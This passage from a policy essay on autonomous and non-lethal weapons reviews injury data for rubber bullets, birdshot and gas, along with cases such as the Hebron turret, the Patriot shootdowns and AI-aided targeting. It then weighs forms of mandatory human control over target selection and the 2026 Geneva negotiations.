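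How badly people were hurt depended largely on where the round hit them. Of the 310 eye injuries that Haar and colleagues counted, 261 caused permanent blindness, while 7 of the 738 injuries to the arms and legs caused permanent disability. About half of the deaths followed a hit to the head or neck. Under most instructions, officers should therefore aim at the legs from a safe distance. But officers often fired from too close, and at longer range the rounds flew unpredictably and sometimes hit bystanders.

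*Kinetic Impact Projectiles*, part of a later report on crowd-control weapons, describes a trade-off in setting a minimum firing distance. A round slows down as it flies, so firing from farther away makes it less likely to kill but also makes it harder to hit the legs. Stress reduces the shooter's accuracy further. An automated turret with a rangefinder could avoid some of these problems, because it could be programmed not to fire at anyone too close, and fear would not affect its aim. But it could not stop a round from veering off in flight, and neither a human nor a machine can choose exactly whom the pellets hit when a cartridge scatters a dozen of them.

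*Kinetic Impact Projectiles* (2022) updates an earlier medical review with 19 studies published between 2016 and 2021, which cover 2,190 casualties, including 12 deaths and at least 945 permanent disabilities. Metal birdshot in Indian-controlled Kashmir caused 1,669 of these casualties. Birdshot is hunting ammunition, and the local police call it "less-lethal" when they fire it from more than 50 metres away, although the pellets can still blind people at that distance. The ammunition is the same at any range, so the label depends on the shooter keeping that distance.

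Tear gas canisters can also injure people by hitting them. According to *Violence Against Black Lives Matter Protestors*, a review of 29 studies covering 5,131 people found two deaths and 58 permanent disabilities. Flying canisters caused 18 of those disabilities.

### Why nobody knows the death rate

Across 26 studies, 53 of the 1,984 people injured by impact rounds died. That share, almost 3 per cent, is close to meaningless as an estimate of how often the rounds kill those they injure, because one study examined only fatal cases and supplied 17 of the deaths. Without it, the share falls to 1.8 per cent. Another study followed 154 people with eye injuries, all of them permanently disabled, who accounted for more than half of the 300 permanent disabilities. Excluding that study lowers the share with a permanent disability from 15 to 8 per cent.

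These studies include only people who were seen by a doctor or a pathologist. Someone with a bruised thigh usually goes home, and someone who fears arrest may stay away from hospital even with a broken bone. The studies therefore leave out many of the people hit, especially those with minor injuries, which makes the weapons look deadlier per hit than they are.

The count of deaths is also incomplete. The later review found 12 deaths in the medical literature, but it cites a newspaper count that attributes at least 24 deaths to pellet guns in Kashmir alone since 2010. The reviewers described their totals as undercounts in an article published by the Petrie-Flom Center (2021), a Harvard centre for health law.

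The authorities in Northern Ireland recorded how many rounds they fired, so the rate there can be calculated per round instead. The table shows how much the rate depends on the denominator.

| Deaths compared with | Deaths | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured people in studies from 1990 to 2017 | 53 | 1,984 | 1 in 37 |
| The same, without the study of fatal cases | 36 | 1,967 | 1 in 55 |
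| Casualties in studies from 2016 to 2021 | 12 | 2,190 | 1 in 183 |
| Patients at six Northern Irish hospitals in one week of July 1996 | 0 | 155 | None |
| Rounds fired in Northern Ireland, 1970 to 1998 | 17 | 124,829 | 1 in 7,343 |

The last row, by contrast, understates the risk to a person who gets hit, because it gives the risk per round and many rounds hit nobody. The Northern Irish figures come from *Plastic Bullets* (2005) by British Irish Rights Watch, which opposes the weapon. The official count of deaths is 16, according to *Plastic and Rubber Bullets* in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament. Declassified UK explains that a seventeenth person died from a fall after a bullet hit him.

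According to British Irish Rights Watch, rubber bullets killed one person for every 18,611 fired, while the plastic bullets that replaced them, which were supposed to be safer, killed one for every 4,928. Only three deaths from rubber bullets were counted, so the true difference could be much smaller. The figures are still a reason not to rely on a designer's claim that a new munition is less harmful.

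Official injury figures were even less reliable. In 1997 a minister told Parliament that there had been 94 alleged injuries since the start of 1994, or one for every 94 rounds fired (Hansard, 1997). Yet in a single week of that period, police and soldiers fired 8,165 rounds and doctors treated 155 people for plastic bullet injuries, or one for every 53 rounds. The minister's figure probably left out people who went to hospital but never made an allegation.

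Counting injuries per use of force would be better than either method, and researchers have done this for other police weapons. The review *Injury rates following conducted electrical weapons and other less-lethal force modalities* (Nielsen, Munkholm and colleagues, 2025) found average injury rates of 24.5 per cent for electric shock weapons such as the Taser, 20.2 per cent for pepper spray and 30.4 per cent for batons. But rates for shock weapons ranged from 0 to 75.6 per cent across studies, partly because researchers disagreed about what to count as an injury. Two studies, for example, did not count puncture wounds from a Taser's darts. The review left out studies of impact rounds.

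The earlier comparison of two robots assumed that 1 per cent of the people hit by a non-lethal munition would die. That rate is within the range of these figures, but the evidence is too poor to show whether it is right for any particular round.

### The Moscow theatre siege

In October 2002 about 40 armed Chechens took some 850 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. According to *Fentanyl* (May, 2015), they placed explosives around the building and threatened to kill everyone if the authorities tried to end the siege by force. On 26 October Russian special forces released an aerosol meant to put the people inside to sleep. Commandos then stormed the theatre and killed the hostage-takers.

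The aerosol and inadequate medical care together caused 125 deaths, according to Riches, Read and colleagues in *Analysis of Clothing and Urine from Moscow Theatre Siege Casualties* (2012). About one hostage in seven died, which is far worse than any of the figures for impact rounds. KSL's *Lethal chemical now used as a drug haunts theater hostages* reports that Russia acknowledged using compounds related to fentanyl but refused to say which. Riches and colleagues, who worked at a British defence laboratory, later tested clothing from two survivors and urine from a third. They found the anaesthetics remifentanil and carfentanil, the latter being one of the most potent opioids known.

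An anaesthetist adjusts the dose to one patient and watches that patient breathe. Nobody could do either for 850 people of different ages and sizes, sitting at different distances from where the gas came in. Poor medical care contributed to the deaths, and some of those who died might have lived if enough doctors with the right drugs had been waiting outside. Whether such a weapon's effects can be reversed therefore depends partly on whether medical help is at hand. An unsupervised robot that released the same aerosol could leave its victims with nobody to help them breathe.

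The decision to use the gas may still have been defensible. If storming the theatre without it carried more than about a 15 per cent chance that the attackers would kill everybody, using the gas would have saved lives in expectation, even with 125 deaths. But that comparison omits the option of using the gas with better medical preparation.

Human officials made this decision over several days, with time to consult experts. Whatever emotion and practical wisdom they brought to it, the munition they chose still killed many hostages. Keeping a human in charge of target selection does not make a munition's effects predictable. The gas also affected hostages and attackers alike, so using it involved no selection between them.

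### Whether milder weapons make force more common

British governments presented rubber and plastic bullets as an alternative to live ammunition against people throwing stones and petrol bombs. Police and soldiers fired 8,165 plastic bullets in that week of July 1996, and 29,695 in 1981. It is hard to believe that they would have fired as many live rounds, so the milder weapon evidently made it easier to shoot. It did not necessarily do more harm overall, since even far fewer live rounds might have killed more people.

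Many of the dead were not the people the weapon was meant for. Melaugh's *List of People Killed by 'Rubber' and 'Plastic' Bullets* includes eight children among the 17. British Irish Rights Watch reports that inquests found that two girls, aged 12 and 14, were innocent victims whom soldiers shot as they walked home.

Policy made a large difference to how often the security forces in Northern Ireland fired plastic bullets. They fired none between September 2002 and July 2005, then 486 during one weekend of rioting in September 2005, when some rioters fired live ammunition. So commanders can restrain how readily a munition is fired. They may do so less if they don't know how much damage it does. *Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland* warns that under-reporting injuries may lead police to use such weapons for longer and more liberally.

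A field trial in London gives stronger evidence because it assigned Tasers to police shifts at random. *The “Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect”*, by Ariel, Lawes and colleagues, studied the City of London police, who cover the capital's business district, as they began to issue Tasers to frontline officers. The trial ran from June 2016 to June 2017, according to the University of Cambridge. An officer carried a Taser on 400 shifts, which were compared with 400 shifts without one. The police dealt with 5,981 incidents during the trial.

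| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Use of force by officers carrying a Taser | 48% higher than on Taser-free shifts |
| Use of force by colleagues on the same shifts who had no Taser | 19% higher |
| Use of force across the whole police force | 23% higher |
| Physical assaults on officers | 6 on Taser shifts, 3 on the others |
| Times an officer drew a Taser | 9 |
| Times an officer fired one | 2 |

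The officers fired their electroshock weapons only twice in a year. Nearly all the additional force was of other kinds, such as restraint, handcuffing and irritant spray. The trial suggests that carrying a weapon changes the whole encounter. It does not show that people fire a weapon more readily because it is mild.

Ariel and colleagues attribute this to the "weapons effect", a finding from laboratory experiments since 1967 that the sight of a weapon makes people more aggressive. In their account, suspects became more hostile when they saw the Taser, and officers responded with more force. They note that injuries to suspects did not increase, and the trial's abstract reports fewer complaints on Taser shifts. Both results fit the idea that officers were not starting the aggression.

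The evidence that Tasers increased assaults is weak. If they made no difference, at least six of the nine assaults would still fall on Taser shifts about a quarter of the time by chance. The rise in the use of force is more convincing, although officers knew which shifts they were on. Officers with Tasers may also have volunteered for more dangerous calls, in which case the weapon would have affected which officers went to which calls as well as how people behaved. The trial compared them with officers who had no Taser, so it shows little about what happens when a Taser replaces a gun.

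A robot would not become angry when people shouted at it, but a visible launcher on a pole might make the people around it more hostile if the weapons effect is real. Its software would then have more hostile behaviour to detect. Ariel suggests that police officers keep their Tasers out of sight, but an army could hardly hide a turret that it wanted to deter people.

### The turret at Hebron

In 2022 the Israeli army installed a robotic turret above a checkpoint on Shuhada Street in Hebron, a city in the occupied West Bank. It could fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets. The Associated Press article *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* reported that turrets also overlooked the al-Aroub refugee camp, and that they used artificial intelligence to track targets. The manufacturer, Smart Shooter, sells aiming and tracking equipment for infantry weapons.

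The army confirmed part of this. A spokesman quoted in VICE's *Israel Deploys AI-Powered Turret in the West Bank* said the army was examining remotely controlled systems for crowd dispersal, but not remote control of live gunfire. AURDIP's *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*, a copy of a Haaretz report, described the system as still at the pilot stage. Israel says the technology saves Israeli and Palestinian lives. It may well protect soldiers, who no longer have to stand within range of stones, but the army did not publish figures showing whether it saves Palestinian lives.

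Vumetric's *Israel sets robotic target-tracking turrets in the West Bank* (2022) reports that residents told the Associated Press the turrets fired without warning and often covered hillsides in tear gas. The New Arab's *Israel installs remote-controlled weapons system at Hebron checkpoint, alarming Palestinians* quotes Issa Amro, a local activist, who feared that a failure could affect many people because hundreds passed the turret.

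According to these accounts, the machine tracked and aimed while a soldier controlled the weapon remotely. If the turret fired without warning, the soldier was responsible, and the software's lack of wisdom does not explain it. The reports do not make clear whether the software only tracked people the soldier had selected or also suggested whom to track. This matters because, if it made suggestions, the soldier's choice would start from the software's.

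The Hebron turret is therefore close to the armed sentry that needs human consent to fire. It might need little new hardware to fire without consent, since it could already track a moving person and keep a launcher aimed at him. Choosing which person in a crowd to hit would be harder, and nothing in the public record shows that the turret could do that.

Drones have carried non-lethal munitions too. INCLO, a network of civil liberties groups, and the medical charity Physicians for Human Rights cite a United Nations inquiry into the 2018 protests in Gaza, which found that a drone had dropped tear gas on a clearly marked field hospital. A foreign correspondent also saw a drone drop gas above a communal tent where women and children were sheltering, about 500 metres from the border. Nobody has suggested that these drones chose their own targets. A simple list of protected places, like the one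 Howard wanted in the case of the attack on the Kunduz hospital, might have kept the gas off the field hospital if somebody had entered its location.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Air defence provides the clearest record of machines that can fire without human approval. The Patriot, an American missile system, uses software to classify what its radar detects. It can then fire automatically or only when its crew decides to. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Neither the American nor the British government disputes this.

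On 23 March a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning from a mission, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery's crew fired in self-defence. The equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly had probably failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, but their training had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. The inquiry thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if they had waited.

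On 2 April another Patriot misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how the commander ordered the launchers to be ready in case they were needed. The system was in automatic mode, so making them ready allowed it to fire. The commander gave the order without understanding what the system would do next, whereas in the first incident a human had accepted the system's error.

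The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had successfully engaged all nine enemy ballistic missiles it faced. Two of the eleven objects Patriot shot down were friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same campaign, or more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Even a system that rarely misclassifies aircraft will make a noticeable number of mistakes when so many are friendly. The Board recommended giving humans a larger part in operating Patriot.

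A sentry robot at a depot would have the same base-rate problem, because most people who approach it are likely to be peaceful. Villagers are also harder to tell from raiders than aircraft are from missiles.

### AI-generated targets in Gaza

People who approve a program's targets may have very little time for each one. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a program called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man. According to the report, the army knew the program was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

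The Israeli army denied that it used artificial intelligence to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because the army has not released records of how long its analysts took or how often they rejected a name.

If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the people on the list did not belong there. A 20-second check that looks only at sex would remove a woman the software had marked by mistake, but it would leave every man on the list. At that speed, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in a little over 200 hours, but would have no time for the independent check that best protects against automation bias.

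This would be a failure of human control even though a human approved each attack. It does not show that removing the human would help, because the software would have had the same 10 per cent error rate without any check.

### Drones in Ukraine

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, found in a March 2025 report that humans still chose the targets of "AI drones" in Ukraine. In most of these drones, a pilot picks a target through the camera, and the software only steers the drone over the last stretch, when jamming often cuts the radio link. Bondar estimated that this raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent, though the figures did not come from a controlled trial.

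Such a drone finishes an attack that a pilot has started. Once the link is lost, it can no longer receive instructions from the pilot, so a soldier who raises his hands in the last few seconds depends on software that is probably not designed to detect this. But the pilot did consider that particular soldier, which distinguishes this case from an automated sentry that selects people by their features.

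Ukraine's security service described a more autonomous attack on Russian air bases in June 2025. It said that some of its drones switched to artificial intelligence when they lost their signal, and followed planned routes to bombers parked in the open. Satellite pictures confirmed damage to the aircraft, but not the account of how the drones were guided. If that account is accurate, it fits the earlier argument that machines need less judgement to attack large and distinctive objects, especially when humans have chosen them beforehand.

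Claims about drones that choose targets entirely by themselves have weaker support. In the same month Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets with an onboard computer. Its evidence included electronic parts it had examined. Such parts can show that a drone can recognise objects, but not how often it attacks without human approval or how often it is wrong. The claim also comes from a country at war with Russia.

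### AI-aided targeting in Iran

The United States confirmed that it used artificial intelligence in its 2026 campaign against Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US Central Command, said in March that AI tools helped his forces sift large amounts of data in seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. *The Washington Post* gave more detail than Cooper's statement, citing people familiar with the system. It reported that Maven, the targeting system described earlier, had suggested and ranked targets with the help of Anthropic's model Claude.

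On the first day of the campaign, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab. Iranian officials said it killed well over a hundred people, most of them children. *The New York Times* reported in March that a preliminary American inquiry found US forces responsible and traced the mistake to outdated targeting information. Many commentators suspected that AI had selected the school, but the public evidence had not established this.

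Old data would mislead both a person and a program. An analyst with enough time might compare the target file with a recent picture and notice a playground, but one who has to approve hundreds of targets may not look. Faster software could in principle make that comparison for every target, so speed need not make strikes less careful. It does when commanders use the time saved to hit more targets instead of checking the ones they have.

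### The missing case

None of these weapons selected a person and fired a non-lethal munition at them without human supervision, and no well-documented military case of this has come to light. The Hebron turret had an operator, and the Patriot fired lethal missiles. Predicting what an unsupervised non-lethal sentry would do therefore requires judging which parts of the record apply to it.

Injury data from weapons fired by people should apply fairly well to autonomous ones. A rubber bullet that strikes an eye does the same damage whether a person or a machine aimed it, and a person who has stopped breathing needs help just as urgently. Figures on how often police and soldiers fire are much less useful, because they reflect fear, anger, orders and local politics. How often a robot fired would depend on its software and its threshold for firing, and might be far lower or far higher.

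Lessons from failures of supervision are also hard to apply to unsupervised robots. Patriot crews trusted their software too much, but an unsupervised robot has no crew. The commander who installs it decides once whether to trust it, perhaps after a successful trial, and learns of a mistake only if somebody reports it. Injured villagers may be afraid to go near the depot to complain, just as injured protesters have stayed away from hospitals.

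Such a robot could at least keep better records than people have. It could log every round, the distance to the target and the images that led it to fire, which would supply the missing counts of shots fired and people hit. Someone would still have to find the man with the walking stick to learn what happened to him after he limped out of the robot's view.

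## Whether human control over target selection should be mandatory

A log of every shot would help an investigator find out why the robot fired at the man with the walking stick, but only after it had hurt him. Many governments and campaigners want a rule requiring that a human be able to prevent the shot. They often call this "meaningful human control", a phrase that Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. Even governments that oppose a treaty say they favour human control, so much of the dispute is about what it requires.

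### Four things a mandate could require

A law could require humans to do any of the following:

- *Approve each target.* The weapon cannot fire until a person has agreed to that particular target.
- *Approve a class of target within limits.* A person decides what kind of target the weapon may attack, where and for how long, and the weapon selects targets within those limits.
- *Hold a veto.* The weapon announces its target and fires after a delay unless a person stops it.
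- *Keep the ability to shut the weapon down.* A person can switch it off, though perhaps too late to stop a given shot.

The table applies these to the three villagers at the fuel depot.

| Requirement | What happens at the depot | Wisdom about these villagers | Emotion towards them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each target | An operator watches the video and decides whether the robot may fire | Possible, with enough time and a good picture | Possible, though they are figures on a screen |
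| Approve a class | The commander sets the conditions for firing days earlier | Only as foresight | Only as concern for villagers in general |
| Veto | An operator has ten seconds to stop the robot | Possible, if the operator is paying attention | Possible, if the operator is paying attention |
| Shutdown | Somebody hears shots and switches the robot off | Too late for the first person hit | Too late for the first person hit |

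Only approval of each target and a usable veto could let a human supply the wisdom or emotion that the robot lacks when it selects somebody. A law can require the conditions an operator needs to judge wisely, such as a clear view of the situation, enough time and the authority to refuse, though it cannot make the operator wise.

Approving a class of targets leaves much more to the machine than approving each target. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. A government that considers this enough control has in effect decided that a judgement made in advance can replace one about each particular target.

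If the operator does nothing, a robot that needs his approval holds its fire, while a robot subject only to his veto shoots. Suppose, with invented figures, that over a year the robot proposes to fire on 100 villagers and 100 raiders. The operator reviews 70 per cent of the proposals in time. Of those, he rejects 80 per cent of the ones targeting villagers and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the ones targeting raiders.

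| Arrangement | Villagers the robot fires on | Raiders the robot fires on |
|---|---|---|
| No human | 100 | 100 |
| Veto | 44 | 93 |
| Approval of each target | 14 | 63 |

Requiring approval instead of a veto spares 30 more villagers but lets 30 more raiders through. In the earlier threshold example, stopping a hostile person was worth 10 and wrongly killing someone counted as 90, so with live ammunition approval is much better. If wrongly stunning someone counts as 10, the two arrangements are equally good. A milder munition can therefore justify a looser form of control, even though it doesn't make the machine wiser. It doesn't justify having no control, because a veto spares 56 more villagers than no control does and lets 7 more raiders through.

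Shutdown is the weakest of the four measures, and its wording can weaken it further. The GGE on LAWS, a group of government experts meeting in Geneva, asked states in its December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), to ensure that these weapons can be deactivated in good time "and/or" can destroy or disable themselves. Because of the "and/or", a robot that switched itself off after six hours would satisfy this measure even if nobody could stop it sooner.

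### Matching the control to the weapon and the setting

Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, think that no single form of human control suits every weapon. In "Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems" (2021), they argue that a human should prevent a malfunction from becoming a disaster, be accountable for the attack, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives.

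How much human control is needed depends on what the control is for. A good shutdown switch may limit a malfunction, and a commander who approves a class of target can answer for that approval. But if a moral agent has to decide about a particular person, somebody must consider that person before the weapon fires.

Amoroso and Tamburrini use a scale of control that Noel Sharkey, a roboticist, had proposed. At the strict end, a human studies the situation and chooses the target. Further down, a human chooses from a list that a program suggests, approves a target that the program has selected, or has a limited time to veto it. At the bottom, no human takes part. The level a weapon needs depends on three questions:

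1. What is the weapon for, and what does it attack?
2. Where will it operate, and are civilians likely to be there?
3. How does it work, and do features such as learning or long loitering make it harder to predict?

The strictest levels apply by default, and governments have to agree internationally on any exceptions. A defence against incoming missiles could qualify for a looser level, in which a human can veto an attack. The sentry at the depot would not qualify, because it targets people, stands beside a village and operates for weeks.

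This plan fits the evidence better than a uniform rule, since machines have done best against large, distinctive objects far from civilians. The default also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants less control. But somebody has to classify the setting in advance, and settings change, as the depot's did when the shelling began. Negotiators would also have to agree on the exceptions, and governments would want exceptions for weapons they already own.

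Governments could add a fourth question about how badly the weapon injures people and whether they recover. The answer might move a heat beam one step down the scale, but should not move it to the bottom, because the other three answers would stay the same.

### A right to a human decision

The philosopher Peter Asaro defends a mandate without claiming that humans are kinder or wiser than machines. His argument, in "On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems" (2012), runs roughly as follows:

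1. Everyone has a right not to be killed arbitrarily.
2. A killing is arbitrary unless a human being has considered whether it is justified in that case.
3. A machine cannot do this, because it can only carry out a procedure and cannot take part in legal or moral reasoning.
4. So people and governments must not hand machines the authority to start using lethal force.

Asaro compares this to a criminal trial. Even a computer that predicted verdicts perfectly could not try anyone, because a defendant is entitled to have human beings weigh the case. The argument resembles the earlier one about the courtroom spectator, but Asaro adds that the authority to decide comes from the affected person's claim to a human decision.

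The second step is doubtful in war. Armies may attack enemy soldiers without a hearing, because of their status rather than anything they have done. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that the law of war determines whether a killing in war is arbitrary. Asaro therefore has to find the requirement in the law of war itself. He argues plausibly that distinction and proportionality require human judgement, but a commander who judges in advance also exercises it. Asaro must also show that the law requires a judgement about each case, which it does not clearly do.

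Non-lethal munitions weaken Asaro's argument by lowering the stakes, but armies often use them for something close to policing, where his argument is stronger because force has to be necessary against the particular person. Under the United Nations' 1990 principles on police use of force, "non-lethal incapacitating weapons" should be carefully controlled. A villager in a food riot at the depot gate is not a soldier, so she has not given up any protection. If the robot fires a heat beam, her right to life may not be at stake, but her right to bodily security is, and someone should have a reason for hurting her in particular.

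### Somebody to hold responsible

Sparrow gave another reason for a mandate in "Killer Robots" (2007), several years before his essay on respect. He held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly take responsibility for the deaths in it. He then considered who that could be when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people:

1. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could make such mistakes, and cannot control what it learns later.
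2. The commander did not choose the target and could not have predicted it.
3. The machine cannot be punished in any meaningful sense, because it cannot suffer.
4. If none of them can fairly take responsibility, it is wrong to use the weapon.

Philosophers use the term *responsibility gap* for the problem that nobody seems to be to blame when a machine selects the wrong target. But an officer who releases a weapon knowing that it sometimes selects the wrong people has risked their lives, and we can blame her for that even though she didn't choose each victim. We already blame people for what their dogs do. If the risk was small and she took every sensible precaution, perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the same is true when a careful soldier makes an honest mistake.

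Sparrow's argument is strongest against weapons that keep learning after release, because a commander cannot weigh a risk that nobody can estimate. The December 2025 draft addressed this by calling on states to ensure that such weapons could not significantly change their mission parameters without human intervention. It also stated that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". Under that rule, a commander cannot shift blame to the weapon, but holding the commander responsible may still be unfair.

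Requiring a human to approve each target would make an identifiable person answerable for each attack, but this is an improvement only if that person could have decided otherwise. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a human who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. An operator who had only four seconds to assess each target would be in that position.

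Compensation is easier to arrange than blame. A government could promise to pay anyone its robots wrongly injure, even if no officer was at fault. That may be most of what someone bruised by a rubber bullet wants, but someone who loses an eye may reasonably want to know who decided to put the robot there.

### The case against a mandate

Some weapons must fire too quickly for a human to approve each target. C-RAM would be useless if a soldier had to approve each interception of a mortar shell. This is a reason to exempt such weapons from a mandate, not to reject any mandate. A person walking at a normal pace needs more than two minutes to cover the last 200 metres to a fence, so an operator at the depot would usually have time to look.

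Jamming is a harder problem, because an enemy who cuts the radio link can disable every weapon that needs permission to fire. At the Geneva talks in August 2026, Türkiye argued that weapons must keep some autonomy when communications fail, to finish a mission and to defend themselves, according to an automatic and unofficial transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). A fixed sentry can avoid the problem with a buried cable, but a drone over enemy territory can't. Governments that expect to fight an enemy who is good at jamming therefore have the most to lose from strict approval requirements.

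Another objection is that machines may make fewer mistakes than people. This is a strong reason not to replace an accurate machine with a frightened soldier, but a much weaker reason not to let a person veto the machine's shots, because an operator who can only veto cannot add wrongful shots of his own. He can still make matters worse by stopping justified shots, as he did with some of the raiders, who might then go on to kill villagers. Engineers might also make the software less cautious because they expect him to catch its errors. Both risks depend on how an army sets up the system, and the army could measure them in exercises.

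Some opponents reply that approval is often nominal, as when officers approve targets in seconds. A badly written mandate would encourage this by rewarding the army for having a person press a button. A better one would limit how many targets an operator may approve in an hour, and would have the operator look at the scene before seeing the machine's recommendation. These rules would slow targeting, but an army that will not accept the delay is not getting human judgement anyway.

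Some governments say existing law is enough. In September 2026, Russia told a preparatory meeting that the law of war already applies fully to these weapons, that it saw no convincing reason for further restrictions, and that the weapons could reduce harm. Its statement is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript.

Russia is right that the law already applies, and most supporters of a treaty agree. The rule of precautions addresses "those who plan or decide upon" an attack, which presumably means people. But it does not specify how close to the attack their decision must come, or how narrowly they must describe the target, so two armies could read it in good faith and reach opposite conclusions about the depot. Existing law is therefore enough only if each army should settle the question for itself.

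### The public conscience

Supporters of a mandate also appeal to the Martens Clause. Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat, proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899, and several treaties on war repeat it. Under the version in the December 2025 draft, principles drawn from custom, humanity and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect civilians and combatants when no treaty does.

Some lawyers think the clause can by itself make a weapon unlawful. Others think it only reminds governments that an act is not permitted just because no treaty mentions it. On the second view, public revulsion is a good reason to write a new rule but does not itself create one.

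In late 2020, Ipsos surveyed people in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots about using lethal autonomous weapons in war. About six in ten opposed it and two in ten supported it. Most opponents said that machines should not be allowed to kill, and many worried about accountability. Ipsos told respondents that the weapons select and attack targets without human intervention, but not why an army might want them.

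Public opinion on autonomous weapons depends partly on the reasons given for using them. In a 2016 survey, Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more favourable when he told them that other countries were developing the weapons, or that using them would protect American troops. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2022) asked Americans to compare a remotely piloted drone with an autonomous one. People tended to prefer the piloted drone when the two were equally accurate, but moved towards the autonomous one when it was less likely to hit the wrong target.

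These shifts suggest that for many people the objection is one consideration among several, whereas "dictates" sounds like something firmer. They do not show that the objection was shallow, since a conscience can respond to facts. The surveys also asked about killing, so they cannot support a mandate that covers non-lethal munitions too.

### Which rules cover non-lethal force

The 2023 version of the American directive exempts non-lethal force from review by senior officials only when it is also non-kinetic and aimed at materiel. Such force must still meet the general requirement for appropriate levels of human judgement. President Trump's order to update the directive could change this exemption or any other part of it.

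The negotiators in Geneva had more trouble, because their subject is "lethal" autonomous weapon systems. In 2025, one draft defined "lethal" as the capacity to cause death to a person, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The Chair later removed the definition and replaced "death" with "loss of life" (*CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*). Under the December text, a weapon still fit the description even if an army could use it without loss of life, for example to injure people or destroy objects.

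The argument continued in the last week of talks. The United States wanted the description to apply to systems that engage a target "with lethal force". France opposed defining lethality, because the law of war has no such concept, and took the description to include weapons made to injure people or damage objects. Italy wanted to prevent anyone from excluding a lethal weapon from the description by using it only to injure.

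On the final day, 4 September 2026, the Chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put the group's understanding on record. According to a United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description, including how the system engages its target. Neither the purpose the system was designed for nor its primary function matters. The group had considered proposals that used those tests but had not adopted them.

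This is almost the reverse of the American policy on non-lethal weapons, which classifies them by their design and main use. A launcher of rubber bullets could count as non-lethal under that policy and still fall within the Geneva description of a lethal autonomous weapon, because rubber bullets can kill. A system that could not kill would seem to fall outside the Geneva description. The table applies the rules to four unsupervised weapons. The Geneva column is an inference from the Chair's explanation. Falling within the description does not make a weapon unlawful.

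| Unsupervised weapon | Senior review under the 2023 US directive | Geneva description of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle fired at people | Required | Includes it |
| Rubber bullets fired at people | Required | Probably includes it, because they can kill |
| Heat beam aimed at people | Required | Depends on whether the beam can kill |
| Jammer aimed at small unmanned drones | Not required, if the policy on non-lethal weapons applies to jammers | Probably excludes it |

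The Geneva description also excludes systems when the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen the specific target or "specific group of targets" themselves. The Chair gave the example of a particular formation that they had identified. The description still applies if they have only set a category and the system decides which members of it to attack. The American directive draws the same line between a class and a selected target. By this test, the depot robot is autonomous, because its commander had approved conditions and had never heard of the three villagers.

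South Africa proposed describing these weapons as able to "positively identify" a target, hoping to encourage reliability. The change could have had the opposite effect, because a manufacturer could have argued that a robot bad at identifying people fell outside the rules.

### What governments and the Red Cross want

The International Committee of the Red Cross would base the rule mainly on what the weapon targets. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents a person. The wording resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty.

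The committee's reasons for this were practical. It found it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such a weapon would not put civilians, or wounded and surrendering soldiers, at significant risk of unlawful attack. It also expected the weapons to spread to armed groups, criminals and police forces, whose use of them would probably violate human rights law. These reasons don't depend on machines lacking compassion, and most of them also apply to a robot with rubber bullets. However, the proposed ban covers only weapons within the Geneva description, so it might not apply to a sentry that could not kill.

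For attacks on objects, the committee would limit these weapons to things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. It contrasted these with a civilian bus that briefly carries troops. Unlike a tank, whose status seldom changes, the bus may be a lawful target in the morning and carry only civilians by the afternoon, and a machine working from the morning's instructions would not detect the change.

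These rules would permit only part of Canning's plan. A robot could attack an empty tank or an unattended mortar, but if it looked for rifles in people's hands, its target profile would arguably represent a person.

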